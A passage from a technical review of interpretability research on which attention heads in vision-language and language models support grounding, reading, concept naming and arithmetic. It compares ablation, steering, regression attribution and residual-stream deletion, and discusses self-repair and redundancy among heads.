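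The control was also lenient, because comparing against heads selected for mediation fractions near zero is an easier test to pass than comparing against random heads. The ablation curves measure only localisation accuracy, so they cannot show whether ablating the localisation heads leaves identification intact, as a double dissociation would require.

Localisation may also need simpler information than reading does. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the image tokens inside the object's outline, localisation accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed at 35.3%. The model evidently needed to know which positions contained parts of the object, but not how the parts were arranged. The same shuffling would prevent a model from reading the words MILL ROAD. InternVL was more sensitive to token order than LLaVA, with localisation accuracy falling from 72.6% to 37.7%.

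### Suppressing and strengthening concepts

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for heads tied to a concept, such as colour, and tried to turn that concept down or up. Their method starts with a list of words for the concept and takes each word's vector from the model's output vocabulary. If *H* holds a head's outputs for many images and *D* holds the word vectors, the method looks for weights *W* such that

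$$H \approx WD$$

with only a limited number of words in use. It picks the word that best matches the head's outputs across all the images, works out what remains unexplained, and repeats, typically 50 times. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen words explain.

To suppress a concept, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. If a head normally adds a vector *h* to the residual stream, zeroing its output removes *h*, while reversing it makes the head add −*h*, a change of 2*h*. The share of heads they needed is therefore not directly comparable with the share in an ablation study.

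The control was one of the better ones in this literature. It used ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the chosen set and none of the chosen heads. The table gives LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy after ablation as a percentage of the intact model's. Eight heads are 0.8% of the model's total, and 32 are 3.1%.

| Images to classify | Top 8 reversed | Random 8 reversed | Top 32 reversed | Random 32 reversed |
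|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 69 | 100 | 12 | 99 |
| House numbers | 78 | 101 | 17 | 102 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 95 | 3 | 88 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 79 | 92 | 42 | 74 |
| Textures | 101 | 99 | 58 | 96 |

Traffic signs depend on very few heads by this measure, and textures on many more. But an answer had to match the category name exactly, so a model that recognised a sign but worded its name differently would also score zero. The order also varies between models. In Gemma3-12B, reversing 16 heads left 23% of the accuracy on textures and 95% on satellite images.

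Related tasks shared heads. The heads identified for handwritten digits and house numbers overlapped considerably, as did those for two sets of satellite images. Reversing the digit heads also harmed recognition of traffic signs, many of which include numbers. The digit heads are this study's closest link to reading text in images.

The same method removed particular kinds of words from captions. Reversing eight heads cut the number of colour words to 27% of the original, while reversing random heads raised it to 109%. Overall caption quality, measured by similarity to human-written captions, stayed at 96%. Reversing 16 colour heads changed "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". For quantity words, reversing eight heads left 84% of them, and reversing 16 left 10%.

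Multiplying the heads' output by five had the opposite effect, raising the number of colour words to 244% of the original count with 32 heads. The extra detail wasn't always accurate. One caption about two women walking dogs changed to describe three people walking two dogs.

These results are good evidence that the heads influence which words the model writes, but much weaker evidence about which visual features it can detect. A model that leaves "pink" out of a caption might still answer correctly if asked what colour the sweater is. This ranking, like the one by Feucht and colleagues, favours heads that help produce words over heads that detect colour.

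### A weak result in PaliGemma

Ablating highly ranked heads does not always have a clear effect. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) ranked the decoder heads of PaliGemma-3B by their average attention to image tokens and suppressed the top ones. They used another VLM, Gemma-3-12B, to judge whether the captions and answers were accurate.

| Heads suppressed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers to questions |
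|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

The decoder has 144 heads, so 20 heads are 14% of the total. That is a larger share than in any of the studies above, but the effect is much smaller.

Sampling noise could easily explain the results for questions. The experiments used 100 to 200 images. If two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ come from separate samples of *n* images, the standard error of their difference is

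$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The rise from 68% to 72% has a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +17 points with 100 images and −5 to +13 with 200. Using the same images in both conditions would make the comparison more precise, but with 100 images, a four-point rise could come from only four changed answers, all of them improvements. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

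The 17-point drop in caption accuracy is harder to attribute to noise, because its interval runs from 5 to 29 points with 100 images and from 9 to 25 with 200. The smaller drops with 5 and 10 heads are in the expected direction but well within the noise.

General damage could still explain the captions, because Shanbhag and colleagues report no random control. The ranking is also a weakness, because it uses a head's attention to the image as a whole, which poorly predicted a head's contribution in Kim and colleagues' object-naming task.

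The questions may also have been too easy to answer without the image. Shanbhag and colleagues observed that the ablated model more often gave plausible-sounding answers that did not match the image, yet its judged accuracy did not fall. Either these answers were too few to lower it, or the judge accepted some of them.

### Redirecting attention to another part of the image

Gandikota and Bau looked for heads that follow the part of an image a model is describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. The gaze score is the average attention that a head pays to the panel in question:

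$$\text{Gaze}(h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A^h_{k,k}$$

where $A^h_{k,j}$ is the head's attention to panel *j* when the question is about panel *k*. The top 100 heads, 8.7% of the total, also followed the description when the model narrated a whole strip without being asked about particular panels.

To test whether these gaze heads control the description, Gandikota and Bau forced all of the heads' image attention onto one target panel and left their text attention unchanged. They then asked the model what the main action in the strip was, and another language model picked the panel that best matched each answer. On 500 new strips, the answer matched the target panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance and 14.6% when they redirected random heads from layers 20 to 35. Redirecting every head destroyed the model's ability to write, and the match rate fell to 0.9%.

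The size of the gap depends somewhat on the control. When the random heads came from the half of the model with the lowest gaze scores, redirecting them produced a match 38.6% of the time, still less than half the rate for the gaze heads. Redirecting the gaze heads also worked on ordinary photographs, where the model named the chosen object in 76.5% of cases, against 25.9% for random heads.

Steering the model took more heads than disabling an ability. Redirecting ten gaze heads gave a match of 45.3%, and performance peaked at 100 heads before declining. In the same model, masking ten visual retrieval heads removed most of its grounding accuracy. This may be because removing one necessary step can stop a process, whereas redirected heads have to outweigh all the other heads that still carry information from the original location.

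Other rankings gave different heads. With 100 heads selected by the method of Kang and colleagues, only 26 of which were gaze heads, the match was 60.2%. With ten heads, it was 24.3%, and only one head was in common. Selecting heads whose attention moves with the question evidently gives more control than selecting heads whose attention is compact in a single image.

The method also failed in some models. Peak matches were 63 to 69% in Qwen2-VL-7B, Ovis1.5-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, but only 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where random heads reached 26.7%. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form when developers train the image encoder together with the language model. Their best evidence is a pair of models with the same encoder. The match reached 68.7% in Ovis, whose developers trained the encoder further, and 8.3% in Bunny-3B, whose developers kept it frozen. The two models differ in other ways,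 so this remains a hypothesis. Failure to steer a model does not mean that an ability is spread evenly across its heads, because masking 20 heads nearly abolished grounding in a different version of LLaVA-NeXT.

### When steering succeeds and removal fails

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues later applied both kinds of test to the same heads in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026). They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They chose the heads using one set of examples and tested them on 500 others, with random heads from the same layers as the control.

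In this task, the model locates the panel before it reads the letter. At the word "star", 16 binding heads match the word to a panel. A further 16 heads, called relay heads, carry that location to the last position before the answer. There, 32 gaze heads (2.8% of the total) attend to the panel and retrieve the letter. Most of these are among the 100 gaze heads from the comic strips.

Gandikota and colleagues steered the gaze heads by replacing the heads' queries, the vectors that determine what a head attends to, with queries from a question about a different panel. The model then gave the letter in that panel 74.0% of the time. Replacing the queries of random heads never had this effect.

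When these heads were blocked from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time. The tokens between the word "star" and the last position had also picked up the letter, and the model could use that second route. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

However, the gaze heads are close to sufficient for the final step. When only these 32 heads and the token "star" could attend to the image, accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads. Blocking the relay heads' attention to the text left 7.8% of answers correct, compared with 99.8% for random heads, so their step, unlike that of the gaze heads, had no alternative route.

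These results could be consistent with the collapse that Park and colleagues caused by masking 20 heads in the same model, because their intervention was broader. They removed the heads' entire output, whereas Gandikota and colleagues only blocked the gaze heads from the image at one position. If a head both helps to match words to places and retrieves what is there, removing its entire output would disable both functions. The second route may also use some of the same heads at earlier positions.

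Steering a head gives stronger evidence than removing it about what the head carries. General damage can lower a score, but it will rarely make a model give the correct letter from a different panel. Replacing queries is especially convincing because the new queries come from a normal run of the model, while multiplying a head's output by five gives it an influence it may never normally have. Removal is the stronger test of whether an ability depends on certain heads, since a model can follow those heads when they are redirected and still do the task without them.

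### Which abilities are concentrated and which share heads

Grounding is the clearest case of an ability that fails when researchers remove a few heads. This holds across several models and large test sets, and removing random heads does far less damage. Digit and traffic-sign recognition also seem to depend on a few heads, based on experiments with a harsher intervention and a good control. Experiments by Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest the same for localisation, but with a weaker control. The PaliGemma result gives little reason to attribute captioning as a whole to particular heads, although heads tied to certain kinds of word clearly affect captions in LLaVA-NeXT.

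The heads that locate a place in the image appear to be the most widely shared across visual abilities, since removing them harms counting and visual mathematics as well as grounding. What a head retrieves from that place may be more specialised. When Gandikota and colleagues repeated their search with questions about shapes or drawn objects instead of letters, they found partly different gaze heads. This would also fit Feucht and colleagues' finding that some heads can turn both written text and other image content into words.

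Masking OCR heads harms grounding less than masking visual retrieval heads does, so reading and grounding depend on at least partly separate heads. The reverse test would be to mask the visual retrieval heads and ask the model to transcribe text. The model might still read a single word that fills the image, because that requires little searching. On a crowded page, where it first has to find the right line, masking the visual retrieval heads could be as harmful as masking the OCR heads.

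## Redundancy and self-repair among heads

Qwen3-VL-8B's gaze heads normally carried the letter to the answer, but the model could usually work without them because it had a second route. An example with two heads shows how this redundancy leads different methods to opposite conclusions.

### Two heads and one word

Suppose only heads A and B can carry a word from the image to the answer, and the reading score runs from 0 to 1. Either head might be enough by itself, the model might need both, or each might add 0.5 to the score regardless of what the other does.

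| Measurement | Either is enough | Model needs both | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one head | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring one when both are off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient, heads intact 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient, heads intact 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient, heads intact 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

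The coefficients come from a linear regression on runs with random subsets of heads switched off. A head's coefficient is the average score with that head intact minus the average with it off. Suppose a task depends on two heads, and the model scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the other head is intact with probability *p*, the coefficient is 1 − *p* when either head is enough and *p* when the model needs both.

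Removing heads one at a time makes interchangeable heads seem to contribute nothing. When the model needs both heads, the same method attributes the whole score to each of them. Removing the pair shows that the two heads matter together but not how much each contributes. Regression results depend on how many heads are off in each run. With half of them off, regression cannot distinguish interchangeable heads from heads that are both needed. With most of them off, it overstates the importance of heads that have substitutes, and with few off, it gives nearly the same result as removing one head at a time.

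Larger groups of heads that can substitute for one another are harder to detect. If any one of ten heads is enough, and each is left intact with probability *p*, then each head has a coefficient of (1 − *p*)⁹. This is 0.075 when *p* is 0.25 and 0.002 when *p* is 0.5.

### Self-repair in language models

In the example, neither head reacts to the loss of the other. In a real transformer, ablating a head changes the residual stream that later heads and MLPs read, and their output may change in a way that compensates for the missing head. Researchers first noticed this self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model should complete with the correct one of two names. Three "name mover" heads normally copy that name to the output. When researchers ablated them, "backup name mover" heads in later layers copied it instead. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation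 after removing whole layers and called it the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount. Self-repair is the difference:

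$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In several families of language models, later components compensated when a head was ablated. This happened for many heads, especially those in later layers. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model predicted the token better without the head. No fixed correction can therefore recover a head's true contribution from an ablation result.

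Some of the repair involves no other head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller, and the division then enlarges everything that remains. With *S* and *S′* as the divisors before and after the ablation, and every other component held fixed,

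$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

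Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally cancel some of the head's effect. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In each instance, a small number of MLP neurons did much of this cancelling, but the neurons differed between texts.

Attention heads can cancel earlier output too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a word if the model is about to repeat it from earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", it makes a second "love" less likely, which makes the correct word "war" more likely. In the name task, this head and a similar one partly suppress the name that the name movers copy. When the researchers ablated the name movers, these two heads had less to suppress,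 and the resulting change in their output accounted for 39% of the self-repair among later heads.

McDougall and colleagues found that the backup name movers attend less to a name once the name movers have copied it. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit. This is the only one of these mechanisms in which a substitute performs the missing component's function.

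If VLMs have similar backup heads for reading, the usual rankings would tend to miss them. The OCR score measures where a head attends while the model is intact, which is when a backup head would attend least to the text. One could look for backups by ablating the top 20 OCR heads and checking which of the remaining heads then score higher.

It isn't clear why models have backup heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct errors that remain in the answer forming in the residual stream. If an early head fails to copy the name, a later head can then copy it instead. They support this by noting that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. However, heads that do very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups. Some self-repair may also be a side effect of ablation putting the model into a state that never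 occurs naturally.

They do not think self-repair invalidates ablation. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they would usually still rank highest even if self-repair offset half the damage from ablating them. Ablation is most likely to mislead for heads near the cut-off and for tasks on which the repair is complete.

### Supporting an answer and abolishing it

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the three cases in the two-head example as logic gates: OR if either input is enough, AND if the model needs both, and ADDER if their effects add together. They derive that a list of connections must contain every input to the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate, to support a behaviour. To abolish the behaviour, researchers must cut every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND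 gate.

They tested the idea on connections between components in GPT-2 Small. One search started from the intact model and removed connections, while another started from a run on an altered prompt and restored them. As in the two-head table, removal finds AND inputs and restoration finds OR inputs, so they classed a connection as AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration did, and ADDER if both did.

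Cutting one OR connection then had little effect on the output, partly by definition, because the removal search had already passed over those connections. A more informative result is that, in the name task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same known function, such as several name movers. The inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions.

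If a search finds only one input to an OR gate, the choice of input is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the order of the search or its random starting point. When Chen and colleagues added restoration to the search, repeated runs agreed more closely. Undetected OR gates may partly explain why Makou and colleagues extracted different circuits from the same model each time, all of which worked.

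### Naming an object with many heads

The clearest evidence of redundancy in VLMs is the object-naming experiment by Kim and colleagues. They tested ten models from four families (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL), with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on 200 photographs whose main object the model had named correctly.

Blocking the image from one head at a time had revealed little, so the researchers turned to a regression method they call head attribution. For each photograph, they did 10,000 runs, each time blocking the image from a random 75% of the heads and recording the logit of the right answer. They used 80% of these runs to fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which heads were blocked, then tested it on the rest. This took about 0.8 hours of GPU time per photograph in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The formula explained between 77% and 92% of the variance in the logit, depending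 on the model.

A linear fit this good is compatible with complete redundancy, so it does not show that the heads' contributions simply add up. In the two-head example, when each head is left intact a quarter of the time, a linear formula explains 86% of the variance if either head is enough and 40% if the model needs both. The good fit is therefore evidence against most heads being useful only in combination, but many heads could still substitute for one another.

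Kim and colleagues also varied the share of heads blocked in each run, from 12.5% to 87.5%. Blocking more than half produced better rankings, meaning that fewer of the top heads were enough to support the answer or to abolish it. We would expect this from the two-head example if many heads have substitutes, because a head's contribution shows only when its substitutes are blocked.

The strongest sign of redundancy is that abolishing the answer (a logit below 0.2) required cutting off far more heads than were needed to support it (a logit above 0.8). If the heads' contributions added up, the two numbers would be equal, because cutting off a set of heads that supplied 0.8 on its own would leave 0.2. If the model mostly needed its heads jointly, abolishing the answer would take fewer heads. The observed difference is in the direction expected from OR gates, where any one of several heads is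 enough to produce the answer.

The difference does not show that any head changes its behaviour to compensate. It would also arise if each additional head raised the logit by less than the one before, perhaps partly because of the final rescaling. The difference grows with model size, but this is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues counted heads, and larger models usually have more of them, so the count can rise even if the share of heads stays the same.

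The model uses many heads in a consistent way. Some contributed for nearly every photograph and others only for certain kinds of object, and the model used similar heads for photographs of similar objects. When the researchers reworded the question in nine ways, the coefficients for LLaVA-1.5-7B hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.91 for each wording. Sketches and clip art gave similar patterns to photographs.

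In all ten models, attention to the image was a poor predictor of which heads contributed. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing. Ranking heads by total attention to the image could therefore put these heads at the top and make the ability look more redundant than it is.

### Answering from memory when the image disagrees

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found an ability that depends on far fewer heads. They showed VLMs recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object in the image was or what colour it usually is. The models often answered both questions with the colour in the image. The researchers analysed only the examples on which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model.

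One study looked for heads that determine which answer the model gives. It ran the model on two questions about the same image and copied each head's output at the last position from one run into the other. Copying the output of a "promoting" head moved the answer towards that of the source run, while copying the output of a "suppressing" head moved it away. The two kinds made up 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads. The main ablation zeroed only the promoting heads, which were 1.6 to 3.8% of all heads.

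The table shows how often this changed an answer from the usual colour to the colour in the image. PaliGemma 2 is a newer version of the model that Shanbhag and colleagues used in their captioning test.

| Model | Promoting heads | Share of all heads | Answers flipped by removing all of them | Answers flipped by the most effective single head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 1.6% | 84.9% | 41.1% |
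| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 2.7% | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 | 2.3% | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 | 3.8% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 | 1.8% | 88.7% | 18.1% |

The same ablation changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the colour in the image, so the models could still detect the object and name a colour. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that a VLM answers from the image by default and needs a few heads to answer from stored knowledge instead.

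However, they report no ablation of random heads. The unmodified models gave the usual colour in only 18 to 56% of conflicts, so other kinds of damage might also shift answers towards the image. Removing the suppressing heads flipped between 0.5 and 19.2% of the knowledge answers, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect, although those sets of heads were smaller.

The effect extends beyond colour. The researchers repeated the search on other strange images, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found nearly all the same promoting heads. Ablating the heads from the new search flipped 38 to 59% of knowledge answers and 4 to 14% of visual ones. These tests used only 17 to 33 images per model, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

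In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing all 21 promoting heads flipped 145 answers, and 124 of those (85.5%) did not flip when any one of the heads was removed alone. In PaliGemma 2 3B, the share was only 35.3%, and a single head accounted for about 60% of the group's effect.

The first of these results looks like redundancy but could also be a threshold effect. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 2 logits, and two heads each contribute 1.5 to that lead. Removing one head leaves "red" ahead by 0.5, while removing both puts "blue" ahead by 1. If researchers record only the answer, the heads look interchangeable, although neither compensated for the other.

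Lietzow and colleagues favour this explanation because removing single heads still reduced the knowledge answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. One could also test for self-repair by comparing the reduction from removing the whole group with the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone. A much larger reduction for the group would mean that heads had been compensating for one another.

The visual answer seems harder to remove. In another search, the researchers looked for heads that carry colour information from the image by changing the object's colour while keeping the question fixed. Ablating those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of visual answers, depending on the model. This would fit the redundancy that Kim and colleagues found in object naming. But the researchers ablated the heads only at the last position, so some colour information may have reached the answer through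 other tokens.

### Five heads and arithmetic

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that abilities such as arithmetic and writing code depend on a handful of heads, and more so in larger models. This seems to conflict with the evidence of redundancy. They studied six text-only Llama and Qwen models.

The method is another regression, fitted to accuracy instead of logits, that pushes most coefficients to zero. Because it assumes that only a few heads matter, it needs 100 to 200 runs, whereas testing every head of Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024. The next step was to zero the five heads whose removal lowered accuracy most.

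In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0. Scores on general language tests fell by only about one point. Removing the same heads also lowered accuracy on a set of simple sums by 60.2 points, so the drop on GSM8K was not due to small errors building up over long solutions. Replacing the heads' output with averages instead of zeros had nearly the same effect.

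The evidence that larger models are more localised is weaker. The next table adds the share of its original GSM8K score that each model lost.

| Model | Share of heads removed | Intact | Five heads off | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 32.9 | 10.1 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 65.7 | 24.8 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 78.5 | 37.8 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 63.5 | 31.9 | 50% |
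| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 82.6 | 22.1 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.3% | 45.8 | 22.5 | 51% |

The smallest Llama model lost the fewest percentage points, but it also had the lowest original score. Larger Llama models lost a smaller share of their original score, while the Qwen models showed no steady trend with size. One could still argue that the larger models are more localised, because five heads are a smaller share of their total. On a code-writing test, all three Llama models lost about a fifth of their score and all three Qwen models lost over 90%, so model family mattered far more than size.

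Other heads do not always compensate when one is removed. Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head from Llama-3.2-1B reduced accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions to about the level of guessing. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing either of two heads did the same, which suggests that the model needs both. They found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B, and none of their methods produced a large drop in that model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge.

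### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how many heads each method switches off at a time. Bair and colleagues switched off 1 to 5% in each run. In the two-head example, that gives interchangeable heads a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.05 and jointly needed heads 0.95 to 0.99, so their method will find heads without substitutes and miss those with them. Kim and colleagues switched off 75%, which makes heads with substitutes easier to detect. Both groups reported the kind of organisation that their method detects best.

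The arithmetic heads seem to lack substitutes. Earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and another to the second. Removing this pair lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points, and in one run, removing a single head lowered it by 28. If that head was one of the pair, as the order of the list suggests, removing the other had little further effect, as one would expect, since a model needs both numbers to add them.

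But the same study also found signs that some heads can substitute for others. Bair and colleagues compared two searches of Llama-3.1-8B that removed one head at a time. One ranked all the heads once and took the top five. The other removed the most important head, retested the rest, and repeated this until it had five. The repeated search did more damage to all four abilities. For example, it lowered the rhyming score by 59.3 points, compared with 43.4 for the single ranking. Some heads evidently became important only after others were removed.

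The two studies also set different standards, with Bair and colleagues looking for a large drop in accuracy and Kim and colleagues counting the heads needed to remove most of the answer's logit. Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly half its GSM8K score without the five heads, and removing more heads had a diminishing effect. So an ability can depend heavily on a few heads and still partly remain without them.

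The tasks probably still differ, because a sum contains two numbers that the model must retrieve exactly, while many patches of a photograph can show that its main object is a dog. The evidence on model size is still thin, but it suggests that larger VLMs share a task among more heads. In both model families that Lietzow and colleagues tested at two sizes, the most effective single head flipped far fewer answers in the larger model.

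In reading, finding the right line on a page may depend on a few heads that have no substitutes, while many heads might be able to carry information about the characters. Substitutes could also explain why the effect of ablating reading heads often jumps as more heads are removed. In Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, plain-text retrieval still worked after 20 heads were ablated but sometimes failed after 27 were. A threshold effect or a single critical head could produce the same jump.

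Researchers could help separate these explanations by running the regression twice on the same VLM and the same random letter strings, once with 5% of heads turned off and once with 75% turned off. They would need to record the logit of the correct character as well as accuracy, to avoid the threshold effect. With most other heads off, a head that has substitutes should have a larger coefficient, a head that works only in combination should have a smaller one, and a head that contributes independently should have about the same one.

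## Patching and removing information instead of whole heads

When many heads can supply the same characters, the model may still be able to read the text after researchers switch off a few of them. Researchers can instead leave every head on and either delete the information from the residual stream or replace it with information from another image.

### One signal from many heads

Suppose a VLM marks the presence of text with one direction in its residual stream, and later layers read the text only if the signal in that direction is at least 0.5. Twenty heads each add 0.05 to the signal, for a total of 1. Each head also writes unrelated information at right angles to the text direction.

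| Intervention | Text signal left | Unrelated output left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| Five heads off | 0.75 | 75% |
| Eleven heads off | 0.45 | 45% |
| Direction deleted after all 20 heads have written | 0 | 100% |
| Direction deleted after only 12 heads have written | 0.40 | 100% |

Ablating five heads removes a quarter of the signal, but the model still reads as well as before. It stops reading only when eleven heads are ablated, which also removes more than half of the heads' unrelated output. Deleting the direction that carries the signal removes all of the signal and nothing else, as long as the deletion comes after the last head that writes to it. Self-repair isn't needed to explain these results, because no head changes its output when others are ablated.

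A single head can also write many directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which it calls superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5. A network that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this works when features are sparse, because they then seldom interfere.

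Superposition also means that deleting one feature's direction can distort the readings of others. In this example, after the first feature's direction is deleted, a second feature with a value of 1 reads as 0.75 because the two directions partly overlap.

There is good evidence that heads in text-only language models have several jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only 14 heads in GPT-2 Small that seemed to have a single job, which suggests that about 90% have at least two. This does not prove superposition, since a head's jobs could use non-overlapping directions, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out.

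The evidence that single functions are spread over several heads is more mixed. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trained simpler units to replace attention layers, and about 25% of them corresponded to more than one original head. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) looked for superposition across heads in factual recall and found many heads that seemed to do the same thing on some inputs, but no clear case of superposition.

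### Deleting text from the residual stream

Steinberg and Gal applied deletion to reading in five VLMs: Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B. They started with photographs containing signs, labels and screens from a dataset called EgoTextVQA, and made a copy of each with the text painted out. They ran the model on both versions and subtracted one residual stream from the other at each layer $\ell$:

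$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{original}} - h_\ell^{\text{painted out}}$$

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most, to 315 pairs. On other images, they removed the top *N* directions from the stream by projection:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_\ell \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

Each $p_i$ is a unit vector, and the dot product $h_\ell \cdot p_i$ measures how much of that direction the stream contains. The deletion applied at every position, both while the model processed the input and while it wrote the answer.

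At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction alone accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the differences. One direction holds only one number per position, which is too little to distinguish thousands of words. It more likely represents whether text is present, or how much, than what the text is. These are some of the losses in reading accuracy for that model:

| Layers | Directions deleted | Reading accuracy lost (points) |
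|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 32.0 |
| 17 | 3 | 41.2 |
| 17 | 5 | 53.6 |
| 17 | 10 | 54.6 |
| 18 | 5 | 72.7 |
| 17 to 19 | 5 | 56.2 |
| 16 to 20 | 1 | 86.1 |
| 16 to 20 | 3 | 76.3 |

Elsewhere they report a largest single-layer loss of 69.6 points, also at layer 18, so about 70 points is a fair summary. Removing the text from the photographs with two painting programs and with a simple blur gave similar losses, from 64 to 70 points. When they painted over boxes that contained no text and deleted the resulting directions, reading fell by only 0.1 points, so the effect comes from the text and not from traces of the painting.

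Larger deletions give irregular results. Deleting three directions from layers 16 to 20 did less harm than deleting one, and deleting five directions from layers 17 to 19 did less harm than deleting five from layer 18 alone. If the only damage were lost information, deleting more should not help the model read. Some of the damage probably comes from pushing the residual stream into an unusual state, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers may also respond differently when the deletion starts earlier.

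### Why deletion and head ablation are hard to compare

When Steinberg and Gal zeroed the 93 most text-selective heads of Qwen3-VL-4B, reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with an average of 2.1 for ten random sets of 93 heads. The gap between this drop and the 70-point drop from the other intervention is consistent with reading depending on a direction that many heads write, as in the 20-head example, but the two interventions differ in too many ways to establish this.

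The most important difference is that deleting a direction at every position removes text information from the image tokens themselves, while switching off heads leaves it there and blocks some of the routes from it. Deletion has this effect because, by layer 18, the residual stream holds everything that the image encoder, the MLPs and all the earlier heads have contributed. Even if a small set of heads did all the reading, deletion could do more damage than an ablation that missed a few of them.

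The way the directions and heads were chosen also favours deletion. The directions come from measured changes in the stream when text disappears, while the heads come from an attention ratio that doesn't measure what a head writes or how much it attends to the image overall. When Feucht and colleagues ranked heads by their output instead, ablating the top 10% made other Qwen3-VL models unable to transcribe single words. The 70 points are also the largest loss found in a search through the layers, whereas the 8.2 points come from one list of heads.

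The head count may also be wrong. Steinberg and Gal report 20 heads per layer for both the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL, but Huangfu and colleagues report 16 for the 2B version. If the figure for the 4B version is also wrong, the ablation could have missed some heads or cut across the boundaries between them.

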